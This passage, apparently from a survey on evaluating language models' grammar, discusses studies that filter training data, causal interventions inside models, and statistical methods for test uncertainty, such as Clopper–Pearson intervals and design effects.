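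Word frequency can also distort comparisons of training texts. Some researchers had reported that networks learned more grammar from speech addressed to children than from text written for adults, such as Wikipedia. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, note that this advantage disappears once the tests control for word frequency.

Padovani and colleagues tested whether networks learn verb meanings from word order or from neighbouring words. Shuffling the words of each sentence harmed learning more than replacing the nouns, adjectives and adverbs around the verbs. But shuffling was also the more severe change, since it affects whole sentences, while the replacements changed only about 10% to 26% of the words.

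### Learning a construction without examples

Frequency matters less when a network can learn a rare pattern from common ones. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally can't go with a plural noun. They trained networks on 100 million words, roughly as many as a person hears while growing up. They found 2,448 of these phrases in this text, in about 0.02% of the utterances.

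The test used 2,027 new sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. To pass an item, a network had to score the correct phrase above all four alternatives: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing each comparison independently would give 6.25%. Networks trained on the full text scored about 70%. Networks trained without the 2,448 phrases still scored 47%, while simple models that used no more than four words at a time scored 0%.

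The search may have missed a few examples, but Misra and Mahowald showed that this was unlikely to matter. They replaced 300 of the phrases with a scrambled version to see whether a network could learn a pattern from so few examples, and the results hardly changed. In another experiment, they replaced all the phrases with versions like "five beautiful a days". The networks learned this order less well (37%) than other networks had learned the real construction without seeing it, so something else in English must support the real construction.

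To find out what helped the networks learn phrases such as "a beautiful five days", the researchers removed possible sources of support from the training text along with the phrases themselves. Phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go" treat a plural amount as a single unit. Without them, the networks gave "a beautiful five days" a lower probability. The probability also fell when adjectives and numbers followed "a" equally often, instead of adjectives doing so about 15 times as often, as they normally do. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" made almost no difference, and neither the loss of text in general nor four-word sequences could explain the full pattern. This part of the study measured how probable the correct phrases were, not how often they were more probable than the alternatives, so it doesn't show how many more items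 the networks would have failed.

Networks also generally learned the construction better from phrases with many different adjectives and nouns than from a similar number of phrases that repeated the same few words. The frequency of a construction is therefore a poor predictor of whether a network will extend it to new words.

A network also has to learn where a pattern stops applying. People reject "a blue five pencils", and Misra and Mahowald's networks disfavoured such phrases even without having seen the construction. But *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) points out that most experiments of this kind examine what helps networks generalize, and few examine what stops them from overgeneralizing. This gap matters for research on minimal pairs, because a model can fail by extending a pattern too far or not far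 enough.

Misra and Mahowald tested only form. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) also tested meaning, and found that networks trained on human-scale amounts of text generalized the form of "let alone" but not its meaning.

### Removing the evidence for a rule

In 2024, Patil and colleagues extended this method to 15 phenomena from BLiMP. For each one, they trained new networks on a Wikipedia corpus with the sentences that directly illustrate it removed. Accuracy usually fell only a little. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) concludes that memorising examples cannot fully explain language models' success. Yang and colleagues also filtered direct examples out of their child-sized training texts. They conclude that neither the quantity of text nor the number of direct examples is enough to explain why children learn these rules so efficiently.

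Filtering shows that other sentences must help, but not which ones. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for them with influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a particular behaviour. Their score for a sentence is

r = (q · Bg) / √(g · Bg)

Here g describes how small changes to the network's parameters would affect its error on that sentence, q does the same for a set of minimal pairs, and B adjusts for how sensitive the network is to different parameters. The score is high when the changes that help with the sentence also help with the pairs. The denominator keeps sentences that strongly affect the network in every respect from dominating the list.

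For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not directly illustrate it, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the network. For comparison, they removed the same number of random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the high-scoring sentences did more harm for all 15 phenomena in all five networks. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44.

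Many of these sentences share part of the relevant structure. One test pair completes "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate" with either "themselves" or "itself". A helpful training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a similar pronoun but no relative clause. Related rules shared some of their evidence. Removing the sentences that supported one rule lowered accuracy on rules in the same BLiMP category by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for rules in other categories. Even closely related rules therefore depended largely on different sentences, which helps explain how a network can learn one and not the other.

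A good score could also depend on surprisingly little text. The networks scored 82% on pairs in which "only" permits a word such as "ever", but removing the 60,000 chosen sentences lowered the score by 42 points more than removing random ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that the networks' grasp of this contrast is fragile despite the high score. However, they chose the sentences using pairs built from the same templates as the final test, so some of the loss may reflect the wording of those templates and not the rule.

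## What measurements inside the model show

Retraining a network on edited text shows which sentences it needs in order to learn a rule, but not what it learns from them. A network that inflects a thousand verbs correctly might apply one mechanism to all of them, or many separate mechanisms, each tied to particular words or sentence structures. Both kinds of network could get the same score on a set of minimal pairs, so researchers try to tell them apart by examining and changing their internal states.

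### Copying a state from one sentence into another

A transformer represents each word of its input as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. After the last layer, it predicts the next word from the list for the current word. In a causal intervention, researchers can pause the model at any layer, change the list for any word, and let the model continue.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use pairs such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". Unlike the sentences in a BLiMP pair, both are grammatical. An intervention has four steps:

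1. Run the model on "The authors near the senators" and save its state at one layer and one word, such as "authors".
2. Run it on "The author near the senators" as far as the same layer and the matching word.
3. Replace the state there, or part of it, with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are".

If "are" gains on "is", the copied state contains something that can change the model's choice of verb. Copying the whole state may bring along a great deal else, especially when the two sentences have different structures. Researchers therefore often copy it along a single direction:

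new state = b + [(s − b) · a] a

Here b is the state in the sentence under test, s is the saved state, and a is a direction of length 1. Suppose a state had only two numbers, with b = (2, 5), s = (−3, 1) and a = (1, 0). The new state would be (−3, 5), so only the first number changes. A method called distributed alignment search finds a suitable direction by testing and adjusting candidates on sample pairs, without changing the model's parameters.

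The size of the effect is

log [P(is) / P(are)] before + log [P(are) / P(is)] after

If "is" and "are" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 before the intervention and 0.2 and 0.4 after it, the effect is log 6 + log 2, or about 2.5 with natural logarithms. If the probabilities afterwards are 0.3 and 0.2, the effect is still about 1.4, although "is" remains more probable. A positive effect therefore shows that the model's preference shifted, but the shift may be too small to change which word it prefers.

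Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 linguistic tasks, using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Distributed alignment search had the strongest effects, averaging 9.95 in the largest model against 3.42 for the next best method. But the search is flexible enough to find effects that have little to do with grammar. It still succeeded when they replaced the correct next words with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". Judging by their scores for the largest model, at least three-quarters of the effect remained. The search even found effects in an untrained network. A strong effect on one kind of sentence is therefore weak evidence of a grammatical mechanism. The evidence is stronger if the same direction also works on another kind of sentence.

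### One mechanism for seven constructions

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applies this stricter test to Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It uses seven constructions in which a filler such as "who" belongs with a later gap. The table combines two of them, embedded questions after verbs like "know" and those after verbs like "wonder". The last column shows how often each construction occurs in 16,622 English sentences from the web.

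| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) | 504 |
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) | 308 |
| Direct question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) | 82 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) | 20 |
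| Pseudocleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) | 6 |

Boguraev and colleagues looked for a direction using all the constructions except one, then tested it on the one they had left out. In single-clause sentences, the effects were significantly larger than in two control tasks at every word position they tested. One control was subject–verb agreement. The other also required a choice between a full stop and "him", but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object, as "liked" does and "ran" usually doesn't. A direction that only made full stops more likely would have worked on this second control too. The results answer much of the worry that the search is too flexible, and they are good evidence that the models handle these constructions partly in the same way.

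The mechanism is also sensitive to whether the filler is a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). In the regression for the smallest model, the average effect at the verb was about 11.2 when the two sentences had the same kind of filler and 6.9 when they didn't. Whether the search had used the same construction made almost no difference at the verb (9.3 against 8.8), but both factors mattered at earlier words. Standard descriptions of English treat "who" and "what" alike here, so a model that followed only the general rule would not show the effect of matching fillers.

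Transfer was also weaker across clauses. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", a direction from single-clause sentences worked well at the first few words, which look the same in both kinds of sentence. Its effect fell at "said" and grew again towards "liked", where it was clearly above chance. Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the mechanism doesn't generalize well across clauses, though the recovery at the last verb suggests it partly does.

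Embedded questions and relative clauses, the two most common types, gained the least from directions found in other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions appear often enough in training for a model to develop separate mechanisms for them, which it reuses for rarer constructions that resemble them. Two constructions don't fit this explanation, since topicalization is rare but gained little, and relative clauses are common but helped the others little. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how different these constructions are from the rest. That is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and six frequency counts can't test it. The counts also come from a small web collection, not from the models' training text.

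*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) repeated the experiment with direct questions and topicalization on a smaller model, trained on about 100 million words, and found a different result for frequency.

| Source of the direction | Tested on | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Direct questions | 10.6 |
| Topicalization | Topicalization | 9.8 |
| Topicalization | Direct questions | 7.8 |
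| Direct questions | Topicalization | 6.2 |

Directions transferred between the constructions, but less well than within each one. They transferred better from the rare construction to the common one, the opposite of what Desai and Nair had predicted, but this difference disappeared with further training. The effects were weak, at about 3, when the network had processed only 10 million words.

Neither study tested sentences with two gaps, so neither can explain GPT-2's mixed results on parasitic gaps.

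### How similar minimal pairs look inside a model

Interventions need carefully matched sentences, so they usually cover only a few constructions. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measurement on 150,000 minimal pairs in English, Chinese and Russian. For each pair, they subtracted the model's state for the unacceptable sentence from its state for the acceptable one. They then measured how closely the differences for two pairs aligned, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning no relation.

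On average across 104 models, English and Chinese pairs from the same narrow set were much more similar to each other than pairs from different sets were. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the sets into broader categories, the gap in similarity between same-category and different-category pairs roughly halved, and halved again at the broadest level. The models therefore represent the narrow contrasts distinctly but reflect linguists' larger categories only weakly.

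Some of this similarity may come from shared words. In one case, the two unacceptable sentences were "Stephanie imagined that Omar respected herself" and "Beth thinks that Ronald hates herself", and the acceptable versions had "her" instead of "herself". The two pairs scored above 0.6, even though the sentences differ considerably in meaning. Both pairs involve the same rule, but they also swap the same two words, so the measurement can't show whether the similarity comes from the rule or the words.

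In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about units, the individual numbers in a model's state. They studied seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets, they picked the 1% of units in each model that responded most differently to acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

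| Sets compared | Average share of selected units in common |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same set | 63% to 95%, depending on the set |
| Two sets on determiner–noun agreement ("these dogs") | 69% |
| Two sets on subject–verb agreement | 40% |
| Two sets on pronoun agreement | 23% |
| Sets on different types of agreement | 15% to 23% |
| A set on agreement and one on something else | 6% to 8% |

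Chance would give 1%, so items from the same set do involve largely the same units, and different kinds of agreement share some of theirs. In many other categories, the sets don't share units in this way. The quantifier sets shared very few. They include the two sets on "there", on which GPT-2 scored 99% and 24%. If a model handles these two separately, it could easily succeed on one and fail on the other.

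The overlaps are weaker evidence for a specifically grammatical mechanism than they seem. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs without making the sentences ungrammatical, the units that responded overlapped by 13% with the agreement units. The overlap between different types of agreement was not much higher, at 15% to 23%.

The researchers also switched off the selected units and tested the models on new pairs. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 points for randomly chosen units. But the average loss ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in a Gemma model. Accuracy didn't fall more on sets whose two halves shared more units, so finding the same units active across items doesn't show how much a model depends on them.

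### Partial rules in arithmetic

A model may also have neither a general rule nor a list of memorized answers. The clearest worked example comes from arithmetic rather than language. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four open models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

They found no sign of the column-by-column method that children learn. Instead, many individual neurons each followed a narrow rule. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and gave those answers a little more support. Other rules depend on whether a number is even, for example. No single rule picks out 158, but several together can. This simplified example uses invented rules and scores:

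| Rule | 158 | 157 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| The result ends in 8 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If the second rule didn't respond to this subtraction, 158 and 157 would tie, and a slight preference from elsewhere could produce the wrong answer. The model would still get a neighbouring subtraction right if both rules responded to it.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. They switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On prompts covered by that rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other prompts. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer.

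To find out why the model sometimes fails, researchers compared 50 prompts it answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. On the prompts it got wrong, the rules together gave slightly less support to the correct answer, even though more rules applied on average. The difference was small, so it explains the errors only in part.

A model might handle agreement similarly, with separate heuristics for different cases, such as nouns right next to the verb and relative clauses. Its scores would then be uneven across closely related sets of pairs. But the arithmetic study can't show that this happens in language, and its models treat a number such as 226 as a single unit, which makes the column method harder to apply.

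### Tracing individual errors

Very little research has traced a model's failure on one natural-language minimal pair to a specific internal cause. The closest attempt, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), produced a mostly negative result. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues trained small programs called probes to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from the internal states of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, then compared the results with the models' BLiMP scores.

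Probes recovered sentence structure more accurately from some models' states than from others', but those models did not score significantly better on BLiMP overall. Agarwal and colleagues also examined four difficult sets item by item, checking, for example, whether the probe had linked the subject to its verb. On three of the sets, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40% to 60% of pairs in most models. Unrelated results could easily agree that often, since a probe with no connection to the answers of a model that passes half the pairs will match them half the time. A probe shows only what can be recovered from a state, and the model may not use that information when it predicts a word.

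*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct account of errors in computer code. It tested seven models on closing brackets. All of them were always right when a line needed one or two, but most did poorly with three or four, and the GPT-2 models never got four right. In CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters, one small component was almost always correct by itself, while the whole model averaged 96%. Other components promoted several answers at once. For example, one neuron promoted both three brackets and four. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models had reliable components, but unreliable ones outweighed them. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from 0% to around 100% in some models.

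Correcting an error by changing something inside a model doesn't prove that the same thing caused the error. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) makes this point about its own interventions, which often restored a missing ability but never identified one small part of the model that explained the failures.

*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) predicts errors on individual items, but it tests factual recall rather than grammar judgments. It measures how much a model's internal representations of different concepts interfere with each other. In all ten languages tested, wrong answers were more likely on questions with more interference. Ranking questions by interference predicted errors modestly better than an uninformative ranking in Korean, and the improvement was larger in Dutch. This is a correlation, so the difficulty of the questions might cause both the interference and the errors.

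A superficial change to a task can also affect the mechanism a model uses for it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for the connections inside a model that matter most for a task, such as completing "Mary and John had a book, and John gave it to" with the right name. In all three models, the connections found for the version with names did not account for the model's behaviour when letters replaced the names, or vice versa. Two mechanisms can fail to be interchangeable in this way even though they share many parts. Across all seven pairs of task versions that failed like this, the overlap between the two sets of connections was 0.30 to 0.48, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.58 for two halves of the same version.

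### Equal mechanisms, unequal results

A mechanism that works equally well on every item can still produce both passes and failures. Suppose a model's agreement mechanism always favours the correct verb form by 5 bits. The model will pass when the verb's two forms are equally common, but it will fail when the correct form is "combats" if "combat" is common enough to be favoured by 6.7 bits before agreement is counted. Researchers who intervene on the model could find the same mechanism at work on both verbs.

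The mechanism could also receive the wrong information, for example if the network has misclassified a rare verb as singular. Boguraev and colleagues averaged each effect over as many as 400 sentences, which hides such cases. Their results therefore show that a mechanism is shared, but not which sentences it fails on.

Nearly all this evidence comes from small open models because researchers need to read and change a model's internal states, and companies rarely give outsiders that access to commercial systems. The experiments also take a lot of computing time. Boguraev and colleagues needed about 250 hours on two graphics processors to evaluate one model size, and they tested the larger Pythia models on only 96 sentences each.

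Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. For a given pair, Zhou and colleagues listed the other pairs that each model represented most similarly. Two models shared an average of 47% of this list in English, but only 14% in Russian. Mechanisms also change during training. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, Arora and colleagues found that the mechanism for fillers and gaps first linked the filler fairly directly to the end of the sentence, and only later passed information through the main verb as well.

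## What a few test items can establish

Researchers often conclude from a few passed items that a model has an ability, even though the ability would also cover countless untested items. That conclusion needs a further assumption, because very different rules can give the same answers on a short list. For example, a model that understands "let alone" and a model that always chooses "Emma" over "Lisa" can pass the same item. Teachers make the same kind of inference from exams, and it usually works well for them.

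### Why short tests work for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways, so a teacher can choose questions that rule those out. For example, a student who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single haiku is enough to reveal the mistake.

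An interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 to everything that counts as valid and 0 to everything else. Let f* be the correct interpretation and F the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f is in F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose that people hold only the first three interpretations in this invented example:

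| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about rain | 5-8-5 poem about rain | 5-7-5 poem about snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | haiku | not a haiku | haiku |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | not a haiku | haiku | not a haiku |
| Any poem of three lines | haiku | haiku | haiku |
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, but only about rain | haiku | not a haiku | not a haiku |

The question about the 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone by itself, since only people with the correct interpretation answer "not a haiku". A model with the interpretation in the last row would also give that answer but still be wrong about snow. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages. They conclude that exams written for people are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Strictly, models only need to have no misunderstandings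 that people lack.

One study tested whether language models could use concepts they had defined. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, first had to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and they defined 94.2% of them correctly. They then had to classify examples of the concepts they had defined, write new examples, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognized that the lines didn't rhyme.

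The published "potemkin rates" are 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing them. Only the classification rate is a doubled error rate, scaled so that guessing would score 1. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of the examples and failed about 40% of the other tasks. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrongly assumes that all three rates were doubled and halves them all. The standard errors confirm that they weren't. GPT-4o's rate of 0.38 for writing examples comes from about 30 answers and has a published standard error of 0.09, as a plain error rate of 38% would. An error rate of 19%, doubled, would have a standard error of about 0.14.

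The post's other objections are stronger. Students often memorize definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues also didn't test people on the same tasks. They give examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make, but examples don't show how often people fail. Some of the tasks may have been hard, since the psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

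Mancoridis and colleagues acknowledge that a single definition may be too weak a keystone. They simulated longer keystones that also required several correct classifications, and counted a concept as understood if the model got ten further questions right. Longer keystones helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard. If errors are independent, a model with a 28% error rate would meet it about 4% of the time, and a person who is right 95% of the time would meet it only about 60%.

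"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" also tested whether models were consistent with themselves. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in fewer than 2%. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Their grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The paper doubles this rate to 0.62 and calls the result a lower bound on potemkin understanding.

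This last claim is too strong. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then rejected the answer. Many people who understand what cousins are could make that slip. The test is a useful measure of self-contradiction, but it doesn't separate human errors from errors that only a model would make.

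*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and models make similar mistakes when changing one word in a problem about cause and effect changes the right answer. In one problem, Ali turns on the stove and the right answer is that the soup gets colder, but people and models both tend not to say so. These shared errors don't make human exams reliable for models, because a model with a single misunderstanding that people never have could still pass a keystone item.

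### Ten out of ten

Mancoridis and colleagues fully accept the inference that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another random sample from the same source. Ordinary statistics can show how strongly a given number of items supports this inference about more questions of the same kind.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection. The usual 95% confidence interval for a score p on n items is then

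p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This formula breaks down on short tests. If a model gets ten out of ten, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as though ten items had removed all doubt. A better method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the lowest accuracy at which ten out of ten would still happen 2.5% of the time. If θ is that accuracy, then

θ¹⁰ = 0.025, so θ = 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.69.

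A model that fails almost a third of such items could therefore still get a perfect score on ten of them. The table also includes a third method, the Wilson interval, and GPT-2's two scores on the ten-item set of parasitic gaps (six and eight).

| Score | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 8 out of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% | 44% to 97% |
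| 6 out of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |

With the two better methods, neither GPT-2 score rules out an accuracy of 50%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested methods for computing confidence intervals on simulated results with known true accuracy. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider Clopper–Pearson somewhat too cautious.

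Showing high accuracy takes many items, even if the model never fails. By the Clopper–Pearson method, a lower limit of 95% on accuracy requires 72 correct answers without an error, and a lower limit of 99% requires 368. Systematic behaviour would mean following a rule without exception, and no number of correct answers can show that. Researchers instead have to look for exceptions where they are most likely, or find out how the model produces its answers.

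Running a model repeatedly on the same items doesn't replace adding new ones. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. Averaging two runs per item reduces the variance of the score by a third, and unlimited runs would reduce it by only two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

Some researchers avoid variation between runs by making the model always choose its most probable answer. Miller advises against doing this just to gain precision. In a true-or-false version of the same example, a 60% chance of success becomes certain success and a 40% chance becomes certain failure. The variation between runs disappears, but the variation between items triples, so the total is the same as with one ordinary run.

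### Many items from few frames

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. Items that a program makes by filling slots in a few sentence frames usually aren't, because a frame that causes trouble with one verb is likely to cause trouble with others. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if results within a frame are no more alike than results from different frames, and 1 if every item in a frame has the same result. With m items per frame, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

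design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 1,000 items come from 10 frames, then m = 100. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 1,000 items provide as much information as 1,000 / 50.5 ≈ 20 independent ones. The last column of the table below gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a model that scores 80%.

| Frames | Items per frame | Total items | Equivalent independent items | Margin of error |
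|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 | ±18 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 | ±18 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

Writing ten times as many items from the same 10 frames adds almost no information. However many items are written, 10 frames can't provide more information than 10 / 0.5 = 20 independent items. A researcher who treated the items as independent would report a margin of error of ±2.5 points when the correct margin was about ±18.

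The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and real correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports them for two existing tests. In GSM-Symbolic, the maths problems made from templates, the correlation was about 0.74 for a small Qwen model. The standard deviation of the score between samples was 2.7 percentage points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 problems from each of 10 templates. With the 10 templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation was only about 0.04, so the choice of projects mattered much less.

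Researchers can adjust the standard error for related items after a test. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for how much scores on items from the same source vary together. This correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

The correction is unreliable when there are few sources. Qiu also tried estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole templates. With only 10 templates, 95% intervals from this method contained the true score 85% of the time, because ten templates give too little information about how much templates differ. Using estimates of that variation from earlier tests raised the figure to between 93% and 98% for the average score in the less varied samples. A new set of minimal pairs built from a handful of templates would need similar outside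 evidence or more templates.

### Chosen words and the fixed-effect fallacy

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy," in which researchers generalize from the words they happened to choose to all words of that kind.

In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell an example that Clark took from Edmund Coleman. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well on average. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people, and finds that they do significantly better on the nouns. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results can be correct for the words tested, but it would be wrong to generalize either one to all nouns and verbs.

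Some invented numbers show how this happens. If reading times for individual words have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the averages for 20 nouns and 20 verbs will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(50²/20 + 50²/20) ≈ 16 milliseconds.

Testing a thousand more people measures those 40 words more precisely, which makes this accidental difference look more convincing without reducing it. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, tests that ignore one source of variation produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

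Running a language model more times has the same effect as adding participants to a study. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list, using 500 new lists for each condition. With lists of ten words, GPT-4 was right 89.0% of the time when the question came first and 96.6% when the list came first. With lists of 20, it was right 48.2% of the time when the words were "mango" and "peach" and 29.6% when they were "airedale" and "aspidistra".

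The usual formula gives the 89.0% a margin of error of only 2.7 points. That margin is correct for new lists of the same two fruits with the same question, but it doesn't cover other words or other questions. Ball and colleagues therefore treat it as a lower bound on the real uncertainty. GPT-4 is old, and its counting errors are a poor guide to those of newer models, but any model's score can depend on the test words in this way.

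Clark's remedy is to treat the words as a sample too. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends a statistical model of this form:

score = average + effect of the condition + effect of the item + effect of the session + noise

The statistical model estimates how much items differ from each other and includes that variation in the uncertainty about the condition's effect. If the effect also varies between items, the formula needs another term. A study of agreement with and without attractors would need this term if attractors hurt performance on some verbs more than on others.

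Whether this extra uncertainty belongs in the result depends on the claim. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the items in a test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider collection they represent. The average score can be the same for both, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain. Someone who says that a model got 80% of BLiMP right is reporting benchmark accuracy, while someone who says that it knows 80% of English agreement is making a claim that goes beyond the test items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind NIST's advice, also shows how statistical models can estimate the difficulty of each item.

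Statistics still can't turn hand-picked items into a random sample. If a linguist chose ten frames because they were good examples of a rule, a correct interval describes only other frames that linguists would choose for the same reason. Newman and colleagues' equally weighted score largely solves this problem for verbs, because it covers nearly every verb a model's vocabulary allows, but it doesn't sample frames. Nobody has a list of all English sentence frames to sample from, so researchers have to say which sentences their claims cover and vary them deliberately.

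### When a single failure misleads

One failure can disprove the claim that a model never fails. It is much weaker evidence that the model lacks an ability, because the item may be faulty or the model may have failed by chance.

As models improve, faulty items account for a larger share of their apparent failures, so the items that a very good model fails are the ones most in need of checking. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong answer key, and that a model's answer differs from the key on half of those. A model that gets 80% of the sound items right has 190 real failures and 25 false ones, so the key causes 12% of its apparent failures. A model that gets 98% of the sound items right has 19 real failures and the same 25 false ones, so the key causes 57%. These figures are invented, but Tang and Qu found that people did not support the official answer on a share of BLiMP pairs similar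 to the 50 in 1,000 assumed here.

Selecting items because a model failed them creates a different problem. If a model answers each of 1,000 prompts correctly 95% of the time, it will fail about 50 of them in a single run. Someone could publish those 50 as a list of things the model can't do, but the model would get about 47 or 48 of them right on the next attempt. Humanity's First Exam has a milder form of this problem, since its seed questions had already caused an error. A fair test of a suspected weakness uses new items of the same kind, or at least new runs.

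A model can also fail items without making the corresponding error in its own writing. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* deliberately tested the implausible claim that English-to-German translation systems overuse "Ding" ("thing"). The distilled systems preferred a sentence with a misplaced "Ding" in 5.3% of pairs based on human translations, but almost never made this error when translating. In pairs based on machine translations, the figure fell to 1.3%, so most of the apparent weakness came from the test sentences.

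### Competence behind successes and failures

The distinction between competence and performance applies to misleading successes as well as misleading failures. In the examples from *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), a student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student may perform badly despite having it. The paper observes that researchers use the distinction to explain both successes and failures in people, but use it almost only to discount successes in language models.

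Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should take the same care with machines that psychologists take with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They seem to know something about gravity but lack the control over their hands to show it.

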